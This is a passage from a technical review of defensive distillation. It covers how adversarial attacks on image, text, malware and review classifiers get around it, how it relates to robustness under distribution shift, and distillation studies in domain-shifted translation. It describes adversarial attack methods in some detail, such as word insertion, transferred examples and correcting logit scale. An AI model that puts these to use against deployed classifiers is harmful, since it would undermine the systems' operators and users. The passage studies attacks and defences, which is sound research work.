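Papernot and McDaniel published their results on the fast gradient sign method in July 2016, days after Carlini and Wagner's first paper. They do not discuss Carlini and Wagner's new attack, and masked gradients would produce the same fall in the fast gradient sign method's success rate, so their results do not answer the criticism.

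In 2017, Papernot and McDaniel accepted that attackers could evade the original method, either by transferring examples from an undefended network or by using a stronger optimisation attack. They attributed the second weakness to gradient masking and proposed a new version that keeps the temperature at 1 throughout. It trains the student to recognise when the teacher is uncertain:

1. Train a teacher in the usual way.
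2. Run it 20 times on each training image, switching off a different random selection of its units each time, and measure how much the logits vary. Call this variation σ(x).
3. Give the student an extra "outlier" class, and divide each image's label between that class and the correct one.

The outlier class receives α · σ(x)/σ_max, and the correct class receives the rest. Here σ_max is the largest variation for any training image, and α was 0.9 in the main experiments. For example, an image with half the maximum variation gets 0.55 for its correct class and 0.45 for the outlier class. The loss also included a term meant to protect the student against very small changes.

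Little of the original method remains. The student no longer learns the teacher's probabilities for the wrong classes, and the high temperature is gone.

The new student classified 97.28% of unaltered MNIST images correctly, compared with 98.41% for an ordinary network trained for the same time. It rejected fewer than 1% of normal images as outliers. Three attacks fooled the undefended network on 90.8%, 92.2% and 96.0% of attempts. Against two of them, the student correctly classified a large share of the altered images or flagged them as outliers, provided the change had an ℓ2 length below 4. The third, an optimisation attack from Carlini and Wagner's work, still evaded the defence within a certain range of settings.

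Transferred examples worked about as well against the student as direct attacks, and the student flagged them as outliers somewhat more often than it flagged direct attacks. This is evidence against gradient masking, because masking blocks direct attacks but leaves a network vulnerable to transferred ones. However, Papernot and McDaniel used existing attacks, not one designed to defeat the new version of defensive distillation. Carlini and Wagner had recommended testing defenses with such tailored attacks in 2016, since an attack may fail for superficial reasons. Papernot and McDaniel called their evaluation "preliminary" and limited it to MNIST.

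They intended the student to be uncertain about inputs far from its training data, which would also help under distribution shift. They tested it only on MNIST digits and altered versions of them, so they did not test whether it flags unaltered images from another source.

### Text and malware

Soll, Hinz and colleagues (2019) tested the original kind of defensive distillation on text in *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples*. They trained small convolutional networks to sort news articles into four categories and to separate good film reviews from bad ones. The attack inserted, replaced or deleted words. In one case, inserting the single word "Yukos" changed the classification of a report on Olympic basketball from sports to world news.

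| Result | News, no distillation | News, T = 10 to 40 | Reviews, no distillation | Reviews, T = 10 to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 75.9% | 72.8–74.4% | 88.5% | 78.0–82.5% |
| Attack success | 98.2% | 97.2–98.1% | 98.4% | 96.1–97.4% |
| Mean number of word changes | 3.52 | 3.94–4.47 | 14.76 | 17.31–19.29 |
| Success of transferred examples | 36.9% | 32.3–33.7% | 25.0% | 19.9–25.3% |

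Distillation hardly affected the attack's success but lowered the review classifier's accuracy by at least six points. The attack needed more changes on average, mainly because of a few difficult texts. The median rose only from 3 to 4 on the reviews and stayed at 2 on the news. Soll and colleagues suggest that the attack succeeds because it uses the gradient only to rank words by importance. Shrinking the gradient uniformly does not change that ranking unless the gradient rounds to zero.

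They departed from the original method by training the teacher in the usual way, raising the temperature only to produce the soft labels, and giving the hard labels a weight of 10% in the student's loss. Their result therefore applies to a close variant of defensive distillation.

The evidence from malware detection is more mixed. Here a network labels a program as harmful or harmless based on which features it has, such as the permissions an app requests. The first of these studies, *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016), which Papernot and McDaniel co-wrote, used about 129,000 Android apps. The attack could add up to 20 features to a harmful app but not remove any, so that the app would keep working. It fooled ordinary networks on roughly 63% to 69% of the harmful apps they had previously detected. Distillation reduced this to around 40%,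 a much smaller effect than on images, and the distilled networks missed considerably more harmful apps even without an attack.

Stokes, Wang and colleagues (2017) reported a clearer benefit in *Attack and Defense of Dynamic Analysis-Based, Adversarial Neural Malware Classification Models*. They used behavior records from about 2.4 million Windows files run in an emulator. Distillation at T = 10 substantially lowered the success of attacks that changed up to 20 features, while overall accuracy remained comparable. A majority vote among several networks gave more protection than distillation. Three of their six attacks used the Jacobian to choose features, as in the 2015 experiments, and the other three chose features at random. None of the six corrected for the scale of the logits, so gradient masking could explain at least part of the benefit.

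Distillation did worse when tested against a wider range of attacks. Podschwadt and Takabi (2019), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, ran twelve attacks on a network that classified Android apps by their permissions. Seven evaded detection every time, with or without distillation at T = 10. Distillation lowered the success rate of one attack from 96.1% to 90.2% and raised that of the other four. One of those four succeeded 100% of the time against the distilled network, but only 11.7% of the time against the ordinary network, which missed the same share of harmful apps without any attack.

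The dataset held only 398 apps, about 100 of them in the test set, so small differences mean little, but a rise to 100% is too large to dismiss for that reason. On a much larger Android dataset, Podschwadt and Takabi's distilled classifier had a false positive rate of 100%, which made attacks pointless. They suggested that the cause might be too few harmful apps in the data or the features they had selected. Adversarial training made most attacks much less successful, though two still succeeded every time.

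### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

The phrase "distillation defence" now has a second meaning. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) uses it for ways of stopping outsiders from training a copy of a model on its outputs, a problem unrelated to adversarial examples.

Gajjar et al. (2025), in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, attacked classifiers that help manage radio equipment in mobile networks, including one that recognises interference from images of the radio spectrum. The attacker could not see inside the classifier, so it trained a substitute to imitate it. Adversarial examples made on the substitute also fooled the distilled classifier, as Carlini and Wagner's transfer test would suggest. The distilled classifier was still less vulnerable than the undefended one, but adversarial training protected better than distillation. That comparison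 favours adversarial training, however, because Gajjar et al. generated its training examples with the same substitute that the attacker used.

Surveys present the method differently. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites Carlini's work and describes defensive distillation as insufficient on its own. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) repeats the original success rates and attributes them to smaller gradients, which result from saturation. An undated review, *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, recommends the method for autonomous driving and medical diagnosis. It attributes the method's robustness to "less extreme output probabilities", but a distilled network's probabilities are more extreme at test time.

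## Why might a defence against adversarial examples help under distribution shift, and why might it not?

Defensive distillation failed as a security measure, but it might still help under distribution shift. A classifier that receives sketches instead of photographs faces no attacker, so it does not matter whether its gradients are masked. *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) gave one reason to try the method on unfamiliar data. Translation systems hallucinate more often on out-of-domain text, producing fluent sentences unrelated to the source, so a technique that reduces hallucination should also make them more robust to a change of domain. More general arguments are based on the smoothness of the network, the information in soft labels, and theorems that connect small changes in single inputs with changes in a whole distribution.

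### Smoothness and the Wasserstein bound

If a small change to an input can change the loss only a little, then a small change to the whole distribution can change the average loss only a little. To make this exact, one needs a distance between distributions. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that inputs from a distribution P must move to end up distributed like Q:

W(P, Q) = inf_π E_π ‖u − v‖

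Here π is a coupling, a way of pairing inputs u from P with inputs v from Q, and the infimum selects the cheapest pairing. A loss ℓ is L-Lipschitz if |ℓ(u) − ℓ(v)| ≤ L‖u − v‖ for every pair of inputs, so L is a limit on how steep the loss can be anywhere. For any pairing, the difference between the two average losses is then at most L times the average distance moved. Choosing the cheapest pairing gives the bound:

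|E_Q ℓ − E_P ℓ| ≤ L · W(P, Q)

With L = 2 and a distance of 0.05, for example, the average loss can rise by at most 0.1.

This argument applies to defensive distillation only if the method lowers L, the shift is small, and inputs keep their labels as they move. The first assumption looks wrong. Distillation made the gradients tiny at most test images, but L depends on the steepest point anywhere, and the enlarged logits make the network steeper elsewhere. For example, with two classes and a logit difference of 100x instead of x, the slope of the cross-entropy loss approaches 100 instead of 1 where the network is wrong. L is then 100 times larger and the guarantee 100 times weaker, although the two networks give the same answers.

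L is a problem even without enlarged logits. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) lists the logistic loss among those that satisfy the Lipschitz condition, but in a deep network L also depends on how fast the logits change with the input. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2022) note in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* that this makes L extremely large. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022) compared several bounds on artificial data in which the shift moved every input by the same vector. Two earlier bounds based on the Wasserstein distance became looser as the model grew more complex, and one of them quickly became vacuous as the shift grew.

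A rough calculation shows that the bound is far from covering a change such as photographs to sketches. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values between 0 and 1. If turning a photograph into a sketch changes each value by 0.2, the Euclidean distance between the two images is 0.2 × √3072, or about 11. When a model misclassifies an image, it assigns the correct class a probability of at most ½, so the loss on that image is at least ln 2, about 0.69. The bound can therefore guarantee accuracy above zero only if it keeps the average loss below 0.69.

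Carlini and Wagner fooled a distilled CIFAR-10 network with changes whose average length was only 0.60. If the loss starts near zero and reaches 0.69 within that distance, L is at least 1.15. The bound then allows the average loss to rise by about 13, some 18 times the useful limit. Smoothness of this degree therefore gives no assurance that the network will succeed on sketches, though it may still do so.

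Labels cause a separate difficulty. If two classes swap names, accuracy can fall from 100% to 0% even though the photographs stay the same. Kumar and colleagues exclude such cases by setting the distance between two examples to infinity if their labels differ. The distance between two distributions is then also infinite if the class proportions change even slightly, for example from 50% cows to 51%, because some examples must be paired with examples that have a different label.

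### Soft labels and the quirks of a domain

If soft labels keep a student from fitting individual images too closely, they may also keep it from relying on patterns peculiar to one dataset. Papernot and colleagues imagine a badly written 7 to which the teacher assigns a probability of 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1. 7s probably resemble 1s in other handwriting datasets too, so what the student learns about this resemblance may still apply in a new domain.

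However, the teacher learned from the same images as the student, so its uncertainty may reflect quirks of those images. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2021) describes a network trained on photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. The network learns to classify green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, so it misclassifies cows on sandy beaches.

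Suppose the training set contains a few cows on sand, and a teacher that relies on grass to recognise cows labels one of them 0.6 cow and 0.4 camel. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to each logit is proportional to the student's probability minus the label. If the student also gives 0.6 for "cow", its probability differs from the hard label by 0.4, so training still pushes it to find evidence of a cow other than grass. With the soft label the difference is zero, so the image no longer corrects the student's reliance on grass, as it could have with a hard label.

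Zhang and colleagues express the same concern with mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. With S for the student's output, U for the teacher's and Y for the correct label, they write:

I(S; Y) = I(S; U) + I(S; Y | U) − I(S; U | Y)

The left side is the information the student's output gives about the label. The last term is the information the student shares with the teacher that is unrelated to the label, such as information about the background. Imitating the teacher more closely can increase this term as well as the first term. In defensive distillation, the student receives the correct label only through the teacher, which leaves little to increase the middle term. The identity holds for any three variables, so it cannot show by itself that distillation does harm. Whether it does depends on how much of the teacher's information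 concerns the background, and that amount varies with the data.

### Theorems about perturbations and shift

Some theory links robustness to small perturbations directly with robustness to shift. Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, call a network input-robust if its loss f changes little, on average, under the worst perturbation of each input:

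E_P [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of |f(x + δ) − f(x)| ] ≤ ε

Their first theorem covers shifts that move no input by more than r in the max norm. If a network meets the condition on its n training inputs at twice that radius, then with probability at least 1 − θ the gap between its worst average loss under such a shift and its average training loss is at most

ε + M √( [(2d)^(2D/r² + 1) · log 2 + 2 log(1/θ)] / n )

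M is the largest possible loss, d is the number of values in an input, and D is the largest distance between two inputs, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between their values. The ε term comes from the network's sensitivity, and the square-root term accounts for the limited number of training inputs.

The theorem applies to any input-robust network, however it was trained, but the attacks show that defensive distillation does not produce one. The theorem covers a shift of 8/255 per colour value only if the loss is stable under changes of 16/255, or 0.063. Changes averaging 0.023 made the distilled CIFAR-10 network give a chosen wrong answer, so ε must be large.

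The square root is also enormous for images. With d = 3,072, r = 8/255 and values from 0 to 1, D can be as large as 3,072. The exponent is then about 6.2 million and the power has more than 23 million digits, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The theorem supports the idea that robustness to perturbations should help with small shifts, but it gives no usable guarantee at this scale. Yi and colleagues also infer that a more input-robust network will perform better on shifted data because its upper bound is lower, which does not follow because a network with a higher bound may still have the lower loss.

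A second theorem assumes a limit only on the root-mean-square distance that inputs move, so a few can move much further than the rest. For a shift of size r and a tolerance of ε, the network must then be stable out to a radius of 2r/ε. If both are 0.1, that radius is 2, which is 20 times the size of the shift. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that a network stable over a region containing all the data would give almost the same output everywhere. They add that their bounds are vacuous for large changes, such as from photographs to cartoons, in which most pixels vary.

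Their theory fits adversarial training better than defensive distillation. Adversarial training minimises the loss under the worst perturbation found for each training image. If the true worst-case loss averages at most ε, the network is input-robust with a tolerance of 2ε. Defensive distillation computes its loss without perturbed images, so reducing that loss does not guarantee input-robustness.

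Kumar and colleagues obtain a guarantee without limiting L by adding random noise to each input before the network classifies it. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, a shift of Wasserstein distance W can change the average accuracy by at most erf(W/(2√2σ)), where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1. With σ = 0.25, accuracy can fall by at most 16 percentage points at W = 0.1 and by at most 68 points at W = 0.5. For shifts in colour or brightness, they randomly vary the colour or brightness of each input instead of adding Gaussian noise, and measure distance by the size of that change. A tint that alters every pixel can then count as a small shift, but the designer has to know in advance which kind of change to expect.

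Other work borrows in the opposite direction, using the theory of distribution shift to study attacks. Bashivan, Bayat and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Feature Desensitization*, treat ordinary images as one domain and attacked images as another. They start from a bound developed for domain adaptation, the problem of transferring a classifier from one domain to another:

error on attacked images ≤ error on ordinary images + ½ d + c

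The divergence d, which ranges from 0 to 2, measures how well classifiers of a given kind can tell the two domains apart from the network's features. The constant c does not depend on the classifier placed on top of those features. The derivation assumes that one labelling rule is correct in both domains. Bashivan and colleagues reduce d by training the network until a second network can no longer distinguish attacked images from ordinary ones.

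The same inequality applies when the second domain consists of sketches, but with a different value of d. Features that hide the difference between a photograph and its attacked version may still make photographs and sketches easy to tell apart. If photographs and sketches are perfectly distinguishable, ½d equals 1 and the bound allows an error rate of 100%. Defensive distillation trains only on ordinary images, so it is not designed to reduce either divergence.

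### Rescaled logits

Defensive distillation makes a network's gradients vanish by scaling up its logits. This rescaling does not change which class the network predicts, on either familiar or new data, so the vanishing gradients cannot cause any gain in accuracy.

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, confirmed this on a language model that classifies film reviews. They rescaled the logits of a trained model to make it extremely confident. It still classified 88.96% of unaltered reviews correctly, but its accuracy under a word-replacement attack rose from 20.42% to 59.29%. When the attacker first corrected the scale, accuracy under attack fell back to 20.45%.

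Rescaling the logits can change the output of a translation system, which chooses a sequence of words. If the system always takes the most probable next word, rescaling changes nothing. But many systems use beam search, which keeps several partial sentences and compares the products of their word probabilities. Suppose sentence A begins with a word of probability 0.6 and continues with one of two equally likely words, while sentence B begins with the only alternative, at 0.4, and continues with a word of probability 0.9. B has the higher product, 0.36 against 0.30. Doubling the logits squares each probability and then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives A the higher product, about 0.35 against 0.30. A distilled translation system could therefore produce different sentences merely because its logits are larger.

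### The perfect student

The student's training loss is lowest when it matches its teacher, and a student that computed exactly the same function would make the same mistakes on photographs, sketches and every other input. If distillation makes the student better than its teacher on a new domain, the improvement must therefore come from a difference between the two models that the training loss did not reward.

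The training loss depends only on the student's outputs on the training images, so the student can match its teacher on those images and still differ from it on others, such as sketches. The student's behaviour on sketches depends on its architecture, its starting weights and the path that training takes. Soft labels may lead training to a better solution than hard labels do, but the loss doesn't guarantee this.

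Zhang and colleagues tested distillation on Colored MNIST, where the link between colour and label reverses at test time. A student distilled from an ordinary teacher reached 10.28% accuracy, compared with 10.23% for one trained without a teacher. A student reached 11.38% when its teacher was trained with invariant risk minimisation, which discourages reliance on features whose link to the labels varies between training domains. All three scores are close to the 10% expected from a network that relies on colour alone. The two teachers reached only 23.77% and 26.58%, so the comparison shows little about how much robustness a student could gain from a robust teacher. The students were also smaller than their teachers, unlike in defensive distillation.

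A gain under distribution shift could also come from the teacher, which defensive distillation trains at a high temperature. If the teacher already performs better on a new domain than an ordinary network does, a student that closely matches it could perform better too, but the student would be unnecessary because the teacher could be used alone.

### Natural shifts are large and structured

An attack that moves every input by less than ε also moves the distribution by less than ε in Wasserstein distance, because pairing each input with its attacked version is one possible coupling. But natural shifts aren't always small in this sense. Arjovsky points out that images of cows on beaches are far, pixel by pixel, from images of cows in pastures. Closeness can also be measured by probabilities instead of pixels. Arjovsky cites a result for a family of such measures that includes the Kullback–Leibler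 divergence. If the test distribution may be any distribution within a fixed divergence of the training one, then whichever of two classifiers has the lower error on the training distribution also has the lower worst-case error. Under that assumption alone, there is no reason to expect a special method to improve on ordinary training.

Nobody chooses natural shifts to exploit a particular network, as an attacker chooses adversarial examples. A worst-case guarantee covers many changes that never occur in practice, and providing it may reduce the network's accuracy on other inputs.

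Resistance to small changes can even favour the wrong feature. In Colored MNIST, turning a green digit red requires a large change to every stroke, while changing a few pixels can turn a 4 into a 9, which belongs to the other class. A network that relies on colour would therefore resist small perturbations well but fail when the link between colour and label reverses. To avoid this, training must include evidence that colour is unreliable, for instance from comparing domains in which its link to the label differs, and soft labels from a teacher that uses colour do not provide that evidence.

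### Predictions that separate the explanations

A gain on a new domain could come from the high temperature, the information in the soft labels, or the second round of training. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of gains across three variants of the method. The table shows which variants should classify more accurately than an ordinary network under each explanation.

| Source of the gain | One network, hard labels, high T | Student, soft labels, T = 1 | Student, soft labels, high T |
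|---|---|---|---|
| Larger logits | No | No | No |
| High-temperature training | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information in soft labels | No | Little | Yes |
| Second round of training | No | Yes | Yes |

If the gain grows with temperature, that would be evidence that the second round of training is not the whole explanation. It would not distinguish the other two explanations, because a higher temperature also makes the labels softer. Distinguishing them requires the single network trained on hard labels. Another check is to shuffle the teacher's probabilities among the wrong classes, which keeps the labels equally soft but removes the information about which classes are alike. If real smoothness is responsible, the student should also withstand attacks that account for its larger logits, and its advantage should shrink as the shift grows.

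Temperature can affect which solution training finds. Let V be the last layer's weights divided by the temperature T. Training at temperature T minimises the same loss as training at T = 1 with weights V, so both can reach the same solutions. But V starts T times smaller, and under plain gradient descent its learning rate is T² times smaller. Xuan and colleagues add that a low temperature concentrates each update on the wrong class the network most easily confuses with the right one, while a high temperature spreads the update more evenly over all the wrong classes.

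Their results for the 50-layer network, which was trained without a teacher, are relevant to these predictions, but only for common corruptions. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet. The attack is untargeted.

| Training temperature | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-10, attacked | Tiny-ImageNet, clean | Tiny-ImageNet, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26% | 72.53% | 0% | 62.93% | 18.66% |
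| 10 | 95.41% | 73.94% | 0.56% | 64.70% | 21.66% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 74.93% | 91.09% | 63.60% | 21.30% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 73.08% | 94.29% | 61.46% | 18.82% |

Accuracy on corrupted images peaks at a temperature of 10 or 30 and falls almost back to its starting value at 100, where the apparent resistance to attack is highest. At T = 10, the network gains three points on corrupted Tiny-ImageNet images, but the CIFAR-10 network trained at the same temperature still fails almost completely under attack. The gain on corrupted images and the apparent resistance to attack therefore seem to have different causes, as expected from the rescaling argument. A modest gain on corrupted images is also possible without a teacher or soft labels.

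Raina and colleagues found that high-temperature training can also provide some real resistance to attack. They trained the review classifier on hard labels at T = 200 and let the attacker correct the scale of the logits. Accuracy under the word-replacement attack was 31.49%, compared with 21.36% for the same model trained at T = 1, while accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 88.56% to 87.55%. They suggest that the high temperature pushes the logits of different classes further apart, but scaling up the logits would also do that without changing any prediction. A gain that remains after the correction must come from a change in the decision boundaries, which could raise or lower accuracy on a new domain.

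## Does defensive distillation improve translation of text from unfamiliar domains?

Müller, Rios and Sennrich distilled translation systems trained on medical or legal text and measured how well the students translated text from other domains (*Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, 2019, revised 2020). Scores on unfamiliar text rose for both language pairs, but one of the two gains is small enough to be due to chance. Their procedure resembles defensive distillation mainly in using the same architecture for teacher and student. It did not use soft labels or a high temperature. Papernot and colleagues did not test whether distillation helps on data from a new source.

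### Scoring a translation

The scores are in BLEU, which measures how closely a system's output matches a human translation, called the reference:

BLEU = 100 · B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of the output's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference. B is 1 unless the output is shorter than the reference, in which case it is exp(1 − r/c), where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the output. This penalty prevents a system from scoring well by translating only the easy words. Researchers normally add up the counts over a whole test set before computing the score.

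If the reference is "the patient should take one tablet every morning" and the output is "the patient should take two tablets every morning", six of the output's eight words match, as do four of its seven two-word sequences, two of its six three-word sequences and one of its five four-word sequences. The BLEU score is 100 × (0.75 × 0.571 × 0.333 × 0.2)^(1/4), or about 41, although the dose is wrong. A correct paraphrase, "each morning the patient must swallow a single pill", scores zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference. A higher BLEU score means the wording is closer to the reference, which usually but not always means a better translation.

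In translation research, a domain is text from one source. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) trained German–English systems on one domain and tested them on others. Their neural system trained on the Koran scored 15.9 on unseen Koran text but between 0.0 and 1.0 on law, medicine, software and film subtitles. An older statistical system, which builds translations from phrases counted in translated text, scored between 1.8 and 5.5 on the same four domains.

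Hallucination is one reason for such low scores. A neural system predicts each word from the source sentence and the words it has already produced, and nothing in its design ensures that it translates every source word. When Müller and colleagues gave their medical system the German for "But be subtle about it," it produced "pharmacokinetic parameters are not significantly affected in patients with renal impairment".

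In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) examined why such sentences survive. They measured the probability that a medical system gives to each word of a correct out-of-domain translation and of a random medical sentence of the same length. The correct translation was clearly more probable only for the first few words. After that the two were about equally probable, so if a translation starts badly, the probabilities do little to steer it back to the source.

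### The experiment

Müller and colleagues trained a German–English system on about 1.1 million pairs of medical sentences and tested it on 2,000 sentence pairs from each of five domains. They also trained a German–Romansh system on 100,000 sentence pairs, mostly legal text and press releases, and tested it on blog posts. Little translated text exists for Romansh, an official language of Switzerland with about 40,000 native speakers. Both systems were Transformers, the standard neural architecture for translation.

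As a check, they trained another German–English system on all five domains together. The table gives BLEU scores for both systems.

| Test domain | Words absent from the medical training data | Trained on medical text | Trained on all five domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 2.42% | 61.5 | 60.1 |
| IT | 20.09% | 17.1 | 46.9 |
| Koran | 18.63% | 1.1 | 18.4 |
| Law | 9.39% | 25.3 | 66.0 |
| Subtitles | 18.16% | 3.4 | 18.7 |

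The medical system averaged 11.7 on the four unfamiliar domains and the other system averaged 37.5, so most of the loss comes from unfamiliarity rather than the difficulty of the texts. New words explain only part of the loss, since the IT and Koran texts have about the same share of new words but very different scores.

To distil a system (the teacher), Müller and colleagues used it to translate its own training sentences, then trained a student on those translations instead of the human ones. The student had the same architecture and settings as the teacher and started from the teacher's final weights.

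The study compared distillation with three other methods. Subword regularisation randomly splits the words of a sentence into different pieces each time the system trains on it. Reconstruction trains the system to recover the source sentence from its own translation, which penalises translations that lose the content. Noisy channel reranking produces 50 candidate translations and scores each using three probabilities: the translation given the source, the source given the translation, and the translation as a piece of ordinary text. Reconstruction started from a multilingual system that translated in both directions, so the table includes that system too.

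| System | German–English, medical | German–English, four other domains | German–Romansh, law | German–Romansh, blogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural baseline | 61.5 | 11.7 | 52.5 | 18.9 |
| Distillation | 61.1 | 13.1 | 52.5 | 19.3 |
| Subword regularisation | 61.4 | 11.2 | 53.7 | 20.1 |
| Multilingual baseline | 61.4 | 11.7 | 52.8 | 19.6 |
| Reconstruction | 61.5 | 12.5 | 53.4 | 21.2 |
| Reconstruction and subword regularisation | 60.3 | 13.2 | 52.4 | 20.3 |
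| Reconstruction and reranking | 62.8 | 13.0 | 53.3 | 21.6 |

Distillation improved out-of-domain German–English translation more than any other method used alone. Its score on medical text fell slightly, so the gain did not come from a general improvement in the student. On German–Romansh, it gained only 0.4 on blogs, less than any other method. Müller and colleagues singled out reconstruction instead, because it helped both language pairs and a person judged its translations more accurate.

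The system trained on all five domains scored 25.8 points more than the medical baseline on the four unfamiliar domains, and even the larger gain from distillation closed only about 5% of that gap. The paper reports only an average for the distilled system, so the whole gain could have come from law and IT, which account for nine-tenths of the baseline's total over the four domains. Translation of the Koran and subtitles may not have improved at all.

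#### Did it reduce hallucination?

To measure hallucination, the paper's main author judged 100 translated sentences per domain without knowing which system had produced them. The author first judged fluency without seeing the source, then separately judged whether each translation conveyed the source's meaning. A translation counted as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but did not adequately convey that meaning.

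On unfamiliar domains, the neural baseline hallucinated in 35% of cases, the distilled system in 33% and the reconstruction system in 29%. The statistical system hallucinated in only 4%, because its bad translations were rarely fluent. On medical text, the baseline's rate was 2% and the distilled system's was 3%, a difference of one sentence.

With 400 out-of-domain sentences per system, the standard error of the difference between 35% and 33% is

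√(0.35 × 0.65/400 + 0.33 × 0.67/400) ≈ 0.033

or 3.3 percentage points. A 95% interval therefore runs from a fall of nearly 9 points to a rise of nearly 5. This treats the two samples as independent, and the interval would probably be narrower if every system translated the same sentences. Reconstruction's fall of six points also lies just inside its interval. Müller and colleagues themselves concluded that distillation did not consistently make out-of-domain translations more adequate.

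### What the student learned from

The procedure comes from Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*. They began with a word-level version, in which the student learns the teacher's probabilities for each next word. This is the direct counterpart of distilling a classifier. They then extended the idea to whole sentences. For a source sentence s, with q for the teacher's probabilities and p for the student's, the loss is

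−Σₜ q(t | s) · log p(t | s)

The sum runs over every possible translation t, which is far too many to compute. Kim and Rush kept only ŷ, the best translation that beam search finds with the teacher, and the loss became

−log p(ŷ | s)

This is the ordinary training loss with the teacher's translation ŷ in place of the human one, so each word of ŷ acts as a hard label. In the English–German experiments, the translation the teacher produced by always taking its most probable next word had on average only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability. A single translation therefore leaves out nearly everything the teacher computed about the alternatives.

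In *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation*, Zhou, Gu and Neubig (2019) make the same distinction between "soft targets", which have a temperature, and the "hard targets" of the sentence-level method. Müller and colleagues used hard targets, so their experiment tests sequence-level self-distillation, not the effect of a high temperature on a translation system. Kim and Rush tried raising the temperature to 1.5 and 2 in the word-level version, but found that 1 worked best.

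Müller and colleagues also described defensive distillation as an effective protection against adversarial examples. They cited Carlini and Wagner among the papers on the method but didn't mention that those two had broken it. Carlini and Wagner's attack weakens the reason for expecting a benefit, but it doesn't affect the scores.

Choosing hard targets matters more than usual here because the student started as an exact copy of its teacher. Its outputs would already match the teacher's soft targets, so training on those would change it only through random effects such as dropout, which switches off some units during training.

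Training on hard labels makes the student more certain of choices the teacher has already made. If the teacher gives "tablet" a probability of 0.6 and uses the word in its translation, the label is 1, and training pushes the student's probability up from 0.6. Papernot and colleagues intended soft labels to prevent this kind of overconfidence. Kim and Rush measured how strong the effect can be, though in students smaller than their teacher. The distilled student assigned 16.9% of its total probability to its word-by-word translation, compared with 0.9% for a model of the same size trained on human translations.

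### Could the gains be chance?

Training the same system twice gives different scores because the initial weights and the order of the data are random. Müller and colleagues did not report how much their scores varied between runs, but two later papers reported this variation for their own systems on the same test sets. Wang and Sennrich trained each system three times and found standard deviations between 0.16 and 0.29 on the unfamiliar German–English domains, and between 0.09 and 0.39 on the Romansh blogs. Wang, Liu and Lam (*Progressive Translation*, 2023) reported baseline scores of 11.0 ± 0.22 and 19.2 ± 0.23.

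If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.23, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of 0.23 × √2, or 0.33. The Romansh gain of 0.4 is only 1.2 times that, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about one time in five. The German–English gain of 1.4 is more than four times the corresponding standard deviation, so it is probably real.

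This is a rough guide, because a standard deviation from three runs is itself uncertain and the later papers used different software. The distilled student also started from its teacher's weights, so their scores may rise and fall together, which would make the difference between them vary less than the difference between two separate runs.

Hallucination rates vary more between teams. For ordinary neural systems on the unfamiliar German–English domains, the three papers report 35%, 33% and 39%. Differences in the judges' standards probably account for part of this spread. Wang and colleagues had two people rate translations and measured their agreement with the kappa coefficient, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.48 for adequacy and 0.30 for fluency.

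The next table compares distillation with other methods on these test sets. Each number is a change in BLEU relative to the same team's baseline.

| Method | Source | Medical | Four other domains | Law (Romansh) | Blogs (Romansh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Müller and colleagues | −0.4 | +1.4 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| Reconstruction | Müller and colleagues | 0.0 | +0.8 | +0.9 | +2.3 |
| Label smoothing | Wang and Sennrich | +0.6 | +1.5 | +1.7 | +2.2 |
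| Minimum risk training | Wang and Sennrich | −0.1 | +0.8 | 0.0 | +0.7 |
| SSMBA | Wang and colleagues | −0.4 | +1.1 | +0.3 | +1.2 |
| RMP | Wang and colleagues | +0.4 | +1.6 | +0.7 | +2.3 |
| Progressive Translation | Wang and colleagues | −0.4 | +1.6 | 0.0 | +1.2 |

SSMBA creates extra training sentences by corrupting real ones and reconstructing them. RMP adds training tasks in which the previous words of the translation are less informative, so the system must rely more on the source. Progressive Translation has the system write a word-for-word translation, then a reordered one, then the final sentence. On the German–English domains, these three methods cut hallucinations from 39% to between 28% and 30%, a much clearer drop than with distillation.

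Distillation's German–English gain is in the same range as the others', but its Romansh gain is the smallest in the table. Such gains may also depend on having little training data. When Wang and colleagues trained on subtitles instead, Progressive Translation's advantage on other domains fell from 4.3 BLEU with 200,000 sentence pairs to 0.9 with 20 million.

Distillation has also been used to build a single translation model for several known domains. In *Building a Multi-domain Neural Machine Translation Model using Knowledge Distillation*, Mghabbar and Ratnamogan (2020) trained one specialist teacher per domain and distilled them all into a single student, which beat ordinary fine-tuning by up to 2 BLEU. Because the student had seen text from every domain during training, this result provides little evidence about robustness to a new one.

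### Where the German–English gain might come from

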